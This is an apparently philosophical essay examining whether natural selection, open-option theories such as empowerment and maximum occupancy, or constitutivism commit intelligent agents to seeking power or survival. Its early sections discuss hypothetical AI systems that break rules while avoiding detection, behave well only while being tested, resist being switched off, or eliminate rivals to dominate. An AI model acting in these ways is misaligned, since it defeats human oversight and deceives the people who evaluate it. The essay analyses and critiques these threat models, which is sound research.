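Selection requires that agents differ, that later agents resemble earlier ones, and that the differences affect how fast each type spreads. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out these conditions, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems will meet all three. He expects companies and armies to want different systems, developers to adapt new systems from old ones, and people to copy the ones that work best. Generations of AI systems could also be much shorter than human generations, which take about 20 years.

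Hendrycks expects competition to favour AI systems with fewer ethical constraints. If one company orders its AI never to break the law and another orders its AI not to get caught, the second AI has all the first one's options and more. It will therefore tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it. He adds that users are less likely to replace a system that is hard to switch off, and that an AI may spread because it seems useful, even if it isn't.

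Hendrycks calls such systems "selfish", by which he means that they behave in ways that spread their own information, often at the expense of others. A lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in this sense, even though it isn't thinking about its genes. An AI that takes over someone's job may also count. So Hendrycks could be right that selfish systems will spread, even if none of them wants power, or anything else, for its own sake.

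On his second condition, Hendrycks notes that even a system trained from scratch bears some resemblance to earlier ones, because developers reuse designs, data and training methods. This is enough for abilities to pass from one system to the next. But a company that copies a rival's successful design may train the new system to pursue a different goal. For selection to favour a final goal, later systems must usually inherit the goal itself.

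The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and that Hendrycks's argument is not compelling as it stands. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry calls selection a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures in any material, including software, and considers the argument from instrumental convergence much shakier. But in a talk on whether superintelligent AIs will subjugate humanity, he suggests that AI is developing more like domestic animals than wild ones. People bred dogs to be friendly and obedient, and they can choose helpful AI systems in the same way, even when the companies selling those systems compete fiercely.

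The comparison with dogs works as long as people control which systems spread and know what they are choosing, as breeders do when they find out which dogs bite. Hendrycks points to Volkswagen, which installed software that reduced its cars' emissions only during official tests, and warns that an AI might behave well only until it passed its tests. In that case, people would be selecting for the ability to pass tests. Competition between companies doesn't by itself determine whether AI systems come to resemble dogs or wolves.

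### Ending the competition

Selection also works only while competition continues. One agent could end the competition by gaining a lead too large for anyone to challenge. In the growth example, if Spender started with 100 times as much capital as Grower, Grower would overtake it in about 44 years. But if Spender used its early lead to stop Grower, it could spend 10% a year on paperclips indefinitely.

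The 2026 essay treats this possibility as the central issue. It argues that a dominant agent would still need great intelligence to repair itself, watch for new threats and keep its descendants under control. It also calls it contradictory to imagine an agent that is reflective enough to conquer the world but never notices that its goal is an accident of training.

Critics can accept that dominance would require intelligence. A paperclip maker could do all this work just to make paperclips. With no rivals left, it could survive even if it did the work less efficiently than an agent that sought intelligence for its own sake. Häggström's argument implies that it could also notice where its goal came from and not care.

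Berglas agrees that natural selection would stop applying to a single AI without competitors, but he doubts that this would last. Such an AI would have many parts, and any part that improved itself might come to dominate the rest. His example is a theorem-proving component, which "dies" when a better one replaces it. But if the AI replaces the component because the new one helps it make paperclips, its goal determines which parts survive. Parts threaten the goal only if they can spread without being useful to the whole, as cancer cells do in a body.

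Errors in copying a goal are a separate danger, which appears in the last term of the Price equation. Computers can guard against them far better than living things can. Suppose each stored copy of a goal has a one in a million chance of an error at a given point, and the errors are independent. An AI that keeps three copies and follows the majority has about a three in a trillion chance of getting that point wrong. This protects the text of a goal, but not how the AI interprets it after learning something new.

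A reader of Berglas's post suggested that an AI that failed to protect its values would keep drifting until it happened on values that included protecting them. Berglas replied that it would drift until it valued existence, and that selection would then preserve that value. His answer holds only if the AI has competitors. Without them, it might just as well settle on making paperclips, as long as it also protected that goal.

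Agreements could restrain competition without a single ruler. Hendrycks writes that unprecedented global coordination could "thwart natural selection", and he considers regulation and alliances of cooperative AIs as ways to stop selfish ones from spreading. Such an agreement would have to bind newcomers as well as its founders, since a single growth-seeking agent outside it could keep growing while the others held back.

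Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require limits of this kind, perhaps including a ban on creating locusts, but the prospect of enforcing them frightens him. Whoever had the power to prevent dangerous competitors could also suppress experiments, new ideas and harmless ways of life. He also questions whether anyone could control competition at every level, since it occurs inside organisations and minds as well as between them. If nobody could, the selection argument would be stronger, because it only needs competition to remain uncontrolled somewhere. But that competition would also have to last long enough, and reward growth strongly enough, to displace whatever goals agents started with.

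### Contraception and mathematics

Natural selection favoured humans who left descendants. Yet people use contraception, enter monasteries and devote their lives to abstract mathematics. Both sides of the dispute cite this as evidence.

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis point out that what people want can differ from what selection favoured. Evolution gave our ancestors a desire for sex, which usually led to children. Contraception weakened that link, but people kept the desire. Learning why sexual desire evolved doesn't usually make someone stop using contraception, so an intelligent agent can understand the process that produced it without adopting what that process favoured as a goal.

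The 2026 essay looks instead at how far human desires have moved from their origins. A desire to explore the next valley has led people to map the faint radiation left from the early universe, and a desire for status has helped produce rockets and new branches of mathematics. The essay concludes that "when cognition scales, goals generalize", and asks why an AI far more intelligent than humans should stay fixed on paperclips.

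Human history suggests that general intelligence can change a simple drive almost beyond recognition. It is weaker evidence that the changes lead towards intelligence as an ultimate goal. Monks, chess players and mathematicians have moved away from reproduction towards different goals. The essay mentions people who ruin their lives over chess, and winning at chess is about as narrow a goal as making paperclips.

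Humans are a more direct problem for Berglas, who says that existence is the only super goal. He could answer that human departures from this goal are temporary. He allows that some of an agent's goals may be poor ways of surviving, and expects natural selection to correct them eventually. Reliable contraception is recent, and selection takes many generations. Suppose two groups start at the same size, with women averaging three children in one and one and a half in the other, and all the children survive and stay in their mothers' groups. The first group's size relative to the second would double every generation, so after ten generations it would be 1,024 times as large.

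This would change what people want only if children shared their parents' wishes about family size, but people also get their goals from friends, teachers and books. If the correction happened, it would favour people who wanted many children, and they might be no more interested in wealth, power or intelligence than anyone else.

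## Is intelligence a tendency to keep options open?

The arguments so far concern whether reasoning, habit or competition would give an intelligent agent a goal such as power or growth. Some physicists and AI researchers instead use a goal to explain intelligence, proposing that intelligent behaviour is what we see when something acts to keep as many futures open as possible. If they are right, every intelligent agent has freedom of action as a goal, whatever else it seems to want.

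The physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross claims in Edge's *Intelligence As a Property* that upright walking, tool use and cooperation are side effects of a deeper process that "attempts to maximize future freedom of action". His evidence comes from computer simulations of very simple objects.

### Causal entropic forces

*Causal Entropic Forces* (Wissner-Gross and Freer, 2013) adapts an idea from the physics of heat. Entropy measures, roughly, how many arrangements a system could be in. A stretched rubber band pulls back largely because its long molecules have many more ways to be crumpled than straight, so random jostling tends to crumple them. Physicists call this pull an entropic force and write it as F = T∇S, where T is the temperature and ∇S points in the direction in which the entropy S rises fastest.

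Wissner-Gross and Freer count possible futures instead of present arrangements. Starting from a state X, random disturbances could send a system along many different paths over the next τ seconds. The path entropy of X is

S(X, τ) = −k Σ P(path | X) ln P(path | X)

where P(path | X) is the probability of each path and k is a constant that sets the units. (The paper has an integral in place of the sum, because real paths vary continuously.) The causal entropic force is F = T∇S(X, τ). Here T is no longer an ordinary temperature, but a number that sets how strongly the force pushes towards states with more varied futures.

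The time horizon τ makes a large difference. Imagine a counter on a row of five squares that can stay put or move to a neighbouring square on each turn. If all its paths are equally likely, path entropy depends only on how many there are:

| Starting square | Paths over one turn | Paths over two turns |
|---|---|---|
| End of the row | 2 | 5 |
| Next to the end | 3 | 8 |
| Middle | 3 | 9 |

With a horizon of one turn, a counter next to the end has as many futures as one in the middle, so no force pushes it inwards. But a counter in the middle has more futures when the horizon is two turns, so the force then points towards the middle. The force disappears if the horizon shrinks to zero, if nothing is random, or if all positions are alike.

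Wissner-Gross and Freer ran four simulations. In the first, a particle in a box moved to the centre, as far as possible from the walls. In the second, a cart swung a hanging pole upright and kept it balanced, because an upright pole can easily fall to any other angle.

They modelled the other two simulations on intelligence tests for animals. In the first, a large disc stood for the animal, and a small disc was trapped in a tube too narrow for the large one to enter. The large disc knocked another small disc into the tube, which freed the trapped one and gave all three more ways to move. In the second, two discs had to pull both ends of a string together to bring a third disc within reach. Each of the two was subject only to its own force, yet they lined up and pulled at the same time. These behaviours appeared only when the force was strong enough and the horizon long enough. For the cart,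 for example, the horizon had to be longer than the time the pole takes to swing through half a circle.

Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argues that the formula doesn't explain the two simplest results. He calculates that if random disturbances are equally strong everywhere, path entropy is the same from every starting point and the force is zero. The ends of my row of squares matter because they remove paths, but objects in the simulations bounce off the walls. Kappen points out that each bouncing path is a mirror image of one that would have carried straight on, so the walls don't reduce the variety of paths. He allows that the formula might still explain the tool and cooperation results if some of the moving parts are unobserved. If he is right, the particle moved to the centre of its box for a reason the original paper doesn't give.

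### A rule that someone chose

The science writer Philip Ball (2013) gave the work a favourable early account, but noted that nothing makes real particles obey this force and that the researchers "just imposed that property". The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernie Davis were harsher, objecting in the *New Yorker* that the physics was made up.

Ball (2013), in *Stuck in the middle again*, partly defends the paper against them. He says that physicists often ask what would happen if a system obeyed some invented rule, because the answer helps to show which features of a phenomenon are essential. He also quotes Davis, who attributes the disagreement to training. Davis thinks physicists like a short equation that produces something resembling elementary intelligence, whereas psychologists and AI researchers want explanatory or computational power and care very little about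 brevity.

Ball grew more doubtful after watching a promotional video for Entropica, Wissner-Gross's start-up. The video compared the discs to cooperating animals and claimed that the software could earn money trading stocks without being told to. Ball couldn't tell whether the software had made any money or had only done well in a simple simulation. He still thought the paper's claims about real intelligence were modest. That seems generous, since Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest in the paper that their force might be the basis for a "potentially universal" model of adaptive behaviour.

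Ball's defence is a good reason to publish the simulations. But an invented rule can't show what intelligence aims at, because the inventor chose the aim. If Wissner-Gross and Freer had made T negative, the same calculations about the same futures would have pushed the particle towards a corner. The program would have predicted just as far ahead and as accurately, much like the planner in the workshop after a change of score.

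Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that we might expect this rule in nature because agents that kept more futures open would adapt better to change and so might survive more often. This argument from selection would show that keeping futures open is useful for survival, but not that it is part of what intelligence is.

### Empowerment

The Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, summarised the 2013 paper as tracing intelligent behaviour to an impulse to "seize control of future events". That goes beyond the equation, which counts possible futures whether or not anything controls them, including the many open to a leaf in a gale.

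Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as a measure of control. In *Empowerment* (2013), Salge, Glackin and Polani explain the idea using the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even if they have no bottle to open. Most would also rather be rich than poor, healthy than sick, and free than imprisoned. Salge and colleagues think these preferences all reflect a desire to be prepared.

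The empowerment of a state s is the most information that an agent's actions can carry about its later state:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

A is the agent's action, or sequence of actions, and S′ is the state it later observes. I is their mutual information, the number of bits of information that one provides about the other, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The maximum is over all the ways of assigning probabilities to the actions. Empowerment is therefore the most information an agent could send to its future self using only its actions.

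Suppose a robot on a square grid can stay put or move one cell north, south, east or west, and its moves always succeed unless a wall blocks them. Its empowerment over one step is the base-2 logarithm of the number of cells it can reach, counting the one it is in. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, so it can reach 3 cells and its empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. At an edge it can reach 4 cells, which gives 2 bits, and in the middle it can reach 5, which gives about 2.32 bits.

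Now suppose the middle of the grid is icy. Half the time the robot's move works, and half the time it slides at random into one of the five cells. It therefore has a 0.6 probability of ending up in the cell it chose and a 0.1 probability of ending up in each of the others. It can still reach all five cells, but its empowerment falls to 0.55 bits, well below that of a dry corner. If it always slid at random, its empowerment would be zero, although it could still end up in any of the five cells.

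Empowerment can pick out useful places without anyone specifying a task. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, compare a high-empowerment state to the middle of the goal, where a goalkeeper waits for a penalty kick because he doesn't know which way the ball will go. They also calculated empowerment for a simulated taxi, and it was high in places where a taxi driver would want to go. It was generally high in the centre of the map and low in the corners, but it rose near a waiting passenger, because the taxi could do something there that it couldn't do elsewhere.

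This usefulness has limits. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) proves that in worlds with a finite number of states, a position's empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt to an unknown task, as long as the possible tasks don't favour any direction over the others. If they do, a highly empowered position may not help at all. In worlds where states vary continuously, a position can have arbitrarily high empowerment and still give arbitrarily little help.

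*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) describes a case in which maximising a person's empowerment would stop them from getting what they want. The person wants to enter one of several rooms and stands beside a board of on-off lights (pixels, in the paper). Suppose there are three rooms, 15 lights and ten turns. One assistant makes the light switches work but leaves the person unable to enter any room. On each turn the person can flip any one light or none, which gives 16 distinguishable choices, so their empowerment over ten turns is 10 × log₂ 16 = 40 bits. (This version of empowerment counts everything that happens, rather than just the final state.) Another assistant lets the person into the rooms but disconnects the switches. The person can then choose which room to enter and when, or never enter one, which gives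 3 × 10 + 1 = 31 possible histories, or just under 5 bits. Empowerment is higher with the first assistant, so an assistant that maximised it would keep the person out of every room.

Salge and colleagues treat empowerment as a stand-in for evolutionary fitness, which no animal could calculate for itself, and not as the ultimate goal of intelligence. Their main hypothesis is that organisms with no specific goal behave as if they were maximising empowerment, though they say that no work so far establishes this conclusively. On this account, a preference for open options helps an animal survive, much as a dislike of bitter berries does, and the animal gives up that preference when it has a specific goal.

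Hayashi (2025) argues in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that an agent called Self-AIXI would seek power partly for its own sake, as well as to secure future reward. Self-AIXI is related to AIXI, an idealised agent that seeks only reward, but it also predicts its own actions. He bases this conclusion on showing that one of the terms in Self-AIXI's equations can be read as a form of empowerment. But he also proves that, under suitable conditions, Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI. An agent that sought power for its own sake should sometimes sacrifice reward to get it, and in the long run Self-AIXI doesn't.

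### The maximum occupancy principle

In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) propose that "a major goal of intelligence" is to occupy as much as possible of the space of future actions and states. On this view, animals seek food in order to keep moving, whereas most theories treat movement as a way to get food and other rewards.

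Their agent maximises the expected value of

Σ γ^t [αH(A | s) + βH(S′ | s, a)]

over all future time steps t, where γ discounts later steps. H(A | s) is the entropy of the agent's own choice of action, which is highest when it is equally likely to do any of the things it can do. H(S′ | s, a) is the entropy of what happens next once it has acted. The weights α and β set how much each kind of variety counts. The agent must actually behave in varied ways, and it isn't enough that it could.

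The formula has no term for survival, but the agent has reason to stay alive because a dead agent has no choices to vary. Suppose only the variety of its actions counts, and γ is 0.99. One region allows nine moves but has no food, so the agent would die after 20 steps. Another allows only two moves but has food forever. The first region is worth ln 9 per step for 20 steps, or about 40 after discounting. The second is worth ln 2 per step forever, or about 69 after discounting, so the agent chooses the region with food.

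In one experiment, a simulated mouse lured a cat around an obstacle to get at the food behind it. The mouse ran clockwise about as often as anticlockwise. A comparison agent rewarded just for staying alive ran clockwise up to 90% of the time. In another experiment, an agent could open or close a fence that confined its pet. When only the agent's own actions counted, it left the fence open about half the time. When unpredictability in its surroundings, including where the pet went, counted equally, it almost always left the fence open. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism.

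The principle and empowerment lead to different behavior in the same world. On a cart with a pole, an empowerment agent holds the pole nearly upright, because its next action makes the most difference from there. An occupancy agent swings the pole from side to side. An empowerment agent also has no reason to enter a room where actions have random effects, because it has no control there. The same room can attract an occupancy agent with a positive β, unless the agent looks far enough ahead to account for its need for food.

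### Active inference and a world with two meals

Active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues developed, is a neighbouring theory that gives agents explicit preferences. An agent begins with a probability distribution over the states it expects to occupy, and this also serves as a description of the states it prefers. A human body, for example, "expects" to be at about 37°C. The agent then chooses actions with low expected free energy, which is the sum of two terms:

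- Risk is the difference between the states the agent predicts and the states it prefers.
- Ambiguity is how little its observations would tell it about the true state of the world.

A hungry guest in an unfamiliar kitchen might open the fridge both because there may be food inside and because looking will show whether there is.

In *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, Kiefer (2025) argues that active inference, empowerment and maximum occupancy are all ways of maximising entropy under constraints. He also complains that earlier comparisons let agents see everything around them, so active inference had no ambiguity to reduce.

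*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, September 2026) addressed this complaint with a new comparison. Agents moved around a 5 × 5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners. Either source might be empty, and an agent could find out only by going there. Each step used one unit of energy, and an agent that ran out died.

The occupancy agent travelled between the two sources 13.3 times per thousand steps and spent 26% of its time on one or the other. Its movements towards food varied little when it was short of energy, and it wandered when it had plenty.

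The active inference agent's behavior depended on how strictly it was set to follow its best plan. At the setting where its lifespan came closest to the occupancy agent's, it made only 3.8 trips per thousand steps and stood on food 41% of the time. At the strictest setting, it spent 99.8% of its time at a single food source and survived about 4,900 steps on average, compared with about 540 at the loosest.

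The empowerment agent also stayed near one source, but this is a poor test of empowerment. The calculation took so much computation that the agent could look only five steps ahead, too few to reach the other source. The grid may also have put active inference at a disadvantage. Its only informative places were the food sources, and Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect that an active inference agent would explore more widely if there were more to find out. Moreno-Bote is one of the inventors of the occupancy principle, so it would be useful to repeat the comparison in a world designed by a supporter of another theory.

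Even so, the three agents behaved in noticeably different ways, though all of them seem to be keeping themselves alive and active. Anyone who claims that intelligence has a single goal of this kind would have to say which of the three rules describes it. The experiments can't show which one does, because each agent was good at following its own rule.

### The price of death

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote also had to choose a penalty for the active inference agent's death. With a penalty of zero, agents on the looser settings ranked being nearly dead above being well fed. With a penalty of about 1,382, which matched the very low preference for death elsewhere in the model, the agent lived much longer but hardly explored. They settled on 100, which let it survive and explore. The agent's apparent attachment to life therefore depended on a number they had picked partly for the behaviour it produced.

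The occupancy principle seems to avoid this problem, since its agents stay alive without any separate penalty for dying. Kiefer argues that the survival condition is still there, hidden in how the experiments define death. They treat it as a state in which the agent does the same thing forever, so its entropy is zero. When a real body dies, it breaks down and its molecules scatter, which increases entropy. Kiefer says an agent that simply wanted varied and unpredictable futures ought to be attracted to death.

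A supporter could reply that the principle concerns what the agent does, and that a corpse does nothing. This is fair for most of the published experiments, which set β to zero and so count only the variety of the agent's actions. But it concedes much of Kiefer's point. The agent cares about its own continued activity because the designer chose to count only that agent's activity. A different designer could count the activity of a whole colony, and an agent following that rule might sacrifice itself to keep the others active.

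### Choices that close options

Theories that treat intelligence as a tendency to keep options open explain why a goalkeeper waits in the middle of the goal better than they explain why he dives once the striker kicks. Diving one way rules out the other, but it is how he saves the ball. Ji and colleagues distinguish a hiker who climbs to a peak, where many trails begin, from one who sets off down a trail. They have a measure for each kind of behaviour, but neither measure gives the hiker a reason to prefer the trail that leads home.

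Chess players similarly try to give their pieces plenty of moves, then use those moves to force checkmate, which ends the game. A player who valued having many moves for its own sake would let the other king escape.

Learning something can close options too. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that may ring once, after an unknown delay, or may never ring. When the machine starts, an agent can inspect it and learn whether the alarm will ever ring, but the machine's display then stays off for good. Or the agent can skip the inspection and play with the display, using buttons whose effects it already knows. Over the long run, an agent that maximises empowerment always plays, so it keeps control of the display's digits but gives up the only thing worth finding out. In a separate example, an occupancy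 agent, which had to use the same rule every time it was in a given state, read an informative signal only a third of the time.

People also give up options on purpose. Suppose Ana finds ten houses she can afford and signs a contract to buy one. She can no longer buy the other nine, but the seller turns other buyers away because she can't easily change her mind. The seller would have no reason to do that if her promise left all her options open.

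Supporters of these theories can answer that closing some options often opens better ones. Ana will be able to do things in her own house that she couldn't do in a rented room, and people who keep promises get more offers. This is often true, and it helps to explain why keeping options open is good advice for anyone who doesn't yet know what they will want, but it doesn't cover every case. A mathematician with a few days to live may spend them finishing a proof that she will never use. Her choices narrow as the proof nears its end, and she would have more variety in the garden.

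A supporter might count the options that the mathematician's proof gives to others in her field, much as Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues counted the movements of the pet. But the equations don't specify whose options matter, or over what period. A theorist who can choose these afterwards to suit each case can make almost any behaviour fit the theory. If the theorist instead fixes them in advance as the mathematician's own options over her remaining days, finishing the proof counts as a mistake under the theory, though it is hard to see why finishing it would be unintelligent.

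## Does being an agent, or reasoning well, commit one to a particular end?

Under the theories about open options, the dying mathematician is mistaken because a theorist picked a rule that she doesn't follow. Some philosophers, called constitutivists, hope to find an aim that nobody had to pick. They argue that doing anything on purpose involves a certain aim, so every agent must have it, whatever its ancestors or designers were like. If they are right, being an agent commits one to at least one goal, though that goal might not be wealth or power.

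### Trying to win at chess

Katsafanas (2018), in *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*, uses chess to explain constitutive aims. An aim is constitutive of an activity if everyone who takes part has that aim, and if having it is part of what makes their behaviour count as that activity. Someone who moves the pieces legally but doesn't try for checkmate isn't really playing chess. Players can have other aims as well, such as trying out a risky strategy, and may pass up a quick win to pursue them. Katsafanas says an adult who plays to lose is playing a more complicated version of chess, in which a further aim overrules the usual one.

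He adds a principle, which he calls Success, that anyone who aims at something has a reason to do what would achieve it. A chess player therefore has a reason to take the queen if that brings checkmate closer. People who don't care about such reasons can stop playing chess. But if action itself had a constitutive aim, they couldn't escape it by doing something else on purpose, because that would be an action too.

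Some philosophers reject Success because it gives a terrorist a reason to plant a bomb. They say rationality requires only that people either take the means to their ends or give up those ends. Katsafanas replies that this makes little difference for constitutive aims, since nobody can give one up and still act.

It is much harder to show that action has such an aim. Chess has rules and a way to win, but napping, robbing a shop and listening to a concert have no obvious purpose in common. It is also easy to assume the aim by building it into the definition of action. If we define driving as operating a vehicle while obeying the traffic laws, every driver has a reason to stop at red lights, but only because of how we defined driving. That definition is also wrong, because a getaway driver who runs a red light is still driving. A convincing argument has to start from an account of action that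 nearly everyone accepts.

### Velleman and Korsgaard

David Velleman starts from the fact that people usually know what they are doing without having to check. A woman walking to her office doesn't need to watch her feet to know where she is going. As Katsafanas sets it out, Velleman's explanation is that she wants to know what she is doing, and satisfies this desire by forming an expectation of what she will do and then doing it. If she would like some coffee, she will understand herself if she pours a cup but not if she pours the pot down the sink, so her desire to understand herself favours pouring a cup. Velleman concludes that this desire helps to cause every action, and that all action aims at self-understanding.

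Christine Korsgaard starts from the idea that an action belongs to a whole person, not just to part of her. Someone torn between going for a walk and continuing to work needs a principle for choosing, such as following her strongest desire. Korsgaard argues that some principles unify a person more than others, and that only Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative does so fully. This is the rule that people should act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. She calls acting on it self-constitution, because people make themselves into unified agents by doing so.

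Neither theory makes wealth or power an ultimate goal. Velleman's aim is compatible with any life that makes sense to the agent living it, so a paperclip maker that knows what it is can understand itself while making more paperclips. Korsgaard thinks her principle supports most of modern morality, which would rule out much of what people fear from ambitious machines.

Katsafanas objects that both philosophers begin with a modest account of action and end up relying on a more demanding one. Velleman can show that more self-understanding is always better only if people want as much of it as possible. Perhaps people always want some knowledge of what they are doing, but the woman walking to her office may not want as much as possible, just as someone can want to know about the Second World War and be satisfied with a popular history.

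### Spinoza's striving and the will to power

The search for a single aim behind everything we do is much older than constitutivism. In his *Ethics* (1677), Baruch Spinoza argued that each thing strives, as far as it can, to persist in its being, and that this striving is its essence. He thought that only an outside cause could destroy a thing. But Spinoza applied this to everything, including stones, so the striving wouldn't result from intelligence. An AI that switches itself off after finishing a task also looks like a counterexample. Spinoza could say that its engineer was the outside cause, but the engineer gave it all its other goals too, so it would be odd to dismiss only this one as foreign to the machine.

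Katsafanas's own theory comes closer to making power the aim of all action. He borrows the term "will to power" from Friedrich Nietzsche, but uses it to mean seeking out and overcoming resistance to one's ends. His argument relies on a distinction between desires and drives. A desire for an object ends when the person gets it. A drive aims at a kind of activity, and objects are only occasions for that activity, so no object satisfies the drive for good. Katsafanas argues that people moved by drives keep looking for new objects, and therefore for new resistance. On this view, when Katsafanas writes a chapter, he wants to finish it, but he also wants to face and overcome difficulties in writing it.

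Wanting resistance to overcome is different from wanting to dominate others. If two companies compete for the same customers and the smaller one offers to surrender, the larger one's owner will be delighted if he wants control, but will have lost a good opponent if he wants resistance. An agent powerful enough to get anything it wanted without effort would have nothing left to overcome.

Silk, reviewing Katsafanas's *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics*, doubts that all action has this aim. Someone watching an undemanding sitcom doesn't seem to be looking for resistance. Katsafanas answers that the viewer must still pay attention, stay upright on the couch and resist the urge to do something else. Silk replies that the viewer may meet these difficulties without aiming at them.

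Katsafanas's second answer is that an easy action may belong to a larger, difficult one, as moving a pen belongs to writing a paper. Silk points out that this could make the theory trivially true. Every action is part of living a life, and nearly everyone wants to overcome something at some point. If parts always shared the aims of the whole, even dozing in front of the television would aim at power. Huddleston (2016), in *Normativity and the will to power*, also questions whether actions have the aim Katsafanas supposes.

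Even if every action did aim at some power, it wouldn't follow that agents should seek as much as possible. Silk reconstructs Katsafanas's argument for this stronger conclusion roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who acts aims to approve of the action, even with full knowledge of the motives behind it.
2. The will to power is among the motives behind every action.
3. Anyone who acts is therefore committed to approving of the will to power.
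4. Nobody can approve of an aim and justifiably decline to pursue it as far as possible.
5. Anyone who acts is therefore committed to seeking as much power as possible.

Silk questions the third step because people can approve of an action and dislike part of what led to it. For example, someone might be glad to have written a fine novel but regret the spite that led them to start it. The fourth step looks even weaker. Silk notes that it seems reasonable to approve of making money without approving of making as much as possible. Katsafanas himself allows that other values can outweigh the reasons that come from the will to power.

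The theory also doesn't rule out domination. Silk mentions the philosopher Susan Wolf's character JoJo, who wholeheartedly shares the sadistic values of his father, a dictator. Oppressing people can involve plenty of resistance, so the will to power seems compatible with JoJo's values.

The argument probably doesn't apply to machines. Katsafanas supports it with claims about human motivation, and an AI need not have drives. An engineer could build one that wanted to deliver a parcel, preferred the easiest route and had no further wishes once the parcel arrived. It would have a goal and choose ways to achieve it, but it wouldn't seek difficulties.

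### The shmagent

*Agency, shmagency* (Enoch 2006) raises an objection to every form of constitutivism. We can imagine a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but lacks the aim that agents supposedly must have, just as someone who dislikes the rules of chess can play a slightly different game. *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (Ferrero 2009) quotes the shmagent, who grants Korsgaard that acting may require an aim of self-constitution but asks, "why should I act?" If being an agent is as optional as playing chess, the aim gives reasons only to those who already have a reason to be agents.

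Ferrero answers that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, agency includes every other activity, since playing chess, giving it up and wondering whether to play are all things that agents do. Second, anyone who questions whether to be an agent, or asks for a reason to be one, is already using their agency. A person can leave agency for a few hours by taking a sleeping pill, but must first decide to take it.

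Ferrero accepts that there could be beings with no concern for the standards of agency. He says they would pose no philosophical challenge, even if they made sounds like the shmagent's speech, because a parrot could learn to make the same sounds.

Enoch later objected that being unable to avoid doing something doesn't show that you should do it. Someone with an alcohol addiction may have a craving they can't escape, but that doesn't mean they should have another drink. Katsafanas replies that any aim provides some reason, which other reasons may outweigh. In his view, an aim being inescapable shows only that everyone has that reason. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* challenges Enoch's assumption that constitutivists need to worry about whether there is a reason to be an agent.

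Katsafanas thinks that whether shmagents are possible depends on what "action" means. If it covers everything people do on purpose, shmagents are impossible. If it covers only a more refined kind of behaviour, such as movement governed by the categorical imperative, people can escape the aim by doing something less refined.

Leffler (2019), in *New Shmagency Worries*, gives a more realistic version of the objection. He imagines intelligent, knowledgeable Martians who act on ordinary beliefs and desires. They notice facts, weigh them and reach conclusions about what to do. But nothing in their psychology involves the categorical imperative, so they aren't agents by Korsgaard's standard. Unlike the parrot, they can understand the question of whether to become agents, and they seem to have reasons for answering it one way or the other.

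A very capable AI might be like these Martians. It could predict the future, compare plans and run a thousand paperclip factories without being the kind of unified self that Korsgaard describes. She might refuse to call it an agent, but it could still do all of these things. Ferrero's argument would still show that it couldn't debate whether to reason without reasoning, but it wouldn't show that the AI had to care about unity, self-understanding or resistance.

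If "agent" instead means anything that chooses actions based on its goals and beliefs, the AI is one, but being an agent then commits it to much less. In *Constitutivism*, Katsafanas says that the best candidate for a constitutive feature of agency is taking the means to one's ends, which the paperclip maker already does. The philosopher Sharon Street similarly argues that valuing anything at all commits us only to making our values fit together. Neither requirement favours any particular ultimate goal.

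### Would good reasoners agree about morality?

Philosophers in a rival tradition expect reason to lead towards morality and away from dominance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, Kantian philosophers hold that our reasons for being moral come from our nature as rational agents, not from our interests or desires. If they are right, a rational machine would have the same reasons to be moral.

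Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) describes a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing he can't. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, and he couldn't borrow anything. He therefore can't consistently will that everyone follow his principle.

This test may not stop a paperclip maker. Its principle might be to do whatever produces the most paperclips, and it would want everyone to follow that principle. Kantians need a further argument, usually that anyone who values anything must value their own capacity to choose, and therefore the same capacity in others. Street rejects the first step. She thinks people justify each value by appealing to other values they hold, without ever reaching one that all agents must share.

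Armstrong mentions another argument of this type, from the philosopher Alan Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* (1978). Gewirth argued that agents need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose, so they must claim a right to both. He argued that since they claim this right simply because they have purposes, they must, to be consistent, grant it to everyone else who has purposes. Critics usually attack the step from needing something to having a right to it. A burglar, for example, may need the owners of a house to stay asleep without thinking he has a right to their staying asleep.

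Even if an argument of this kind is sound, we might not be able to use it to predict what agents will do. Kantians know that people break promises, and they say that such people are acting badly or irrationally. A powerful AI could be irrational in this sense and still be very good at getting what it wanted.

The philosopher Peter Singer has made a more hopeful case for agreement. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), he compared reasoning to an escalator that may carry people further than they meant to go. People who begin by justifying their conduct to their own group, for example, may come to see that outsiders' interests count just as much. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, Singer discussed how he came to believe in objective moral truths and how they compare with the truths of logic and mathematics. If the two kinds of truth are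 similar, good reasoners might discover moral truths just as separate civilisations can discover the same theorem.

Derek Parfit expressed a similar hope in *On What Matters* (2011). He argued that the best versions of three rival moral theories agree, and compared their supporters to climbers on different sides of the same mountain. He also thought that people would hold similar views about what matters if they knew all the relevant facts, understood the arguments and were free from distorting influences.

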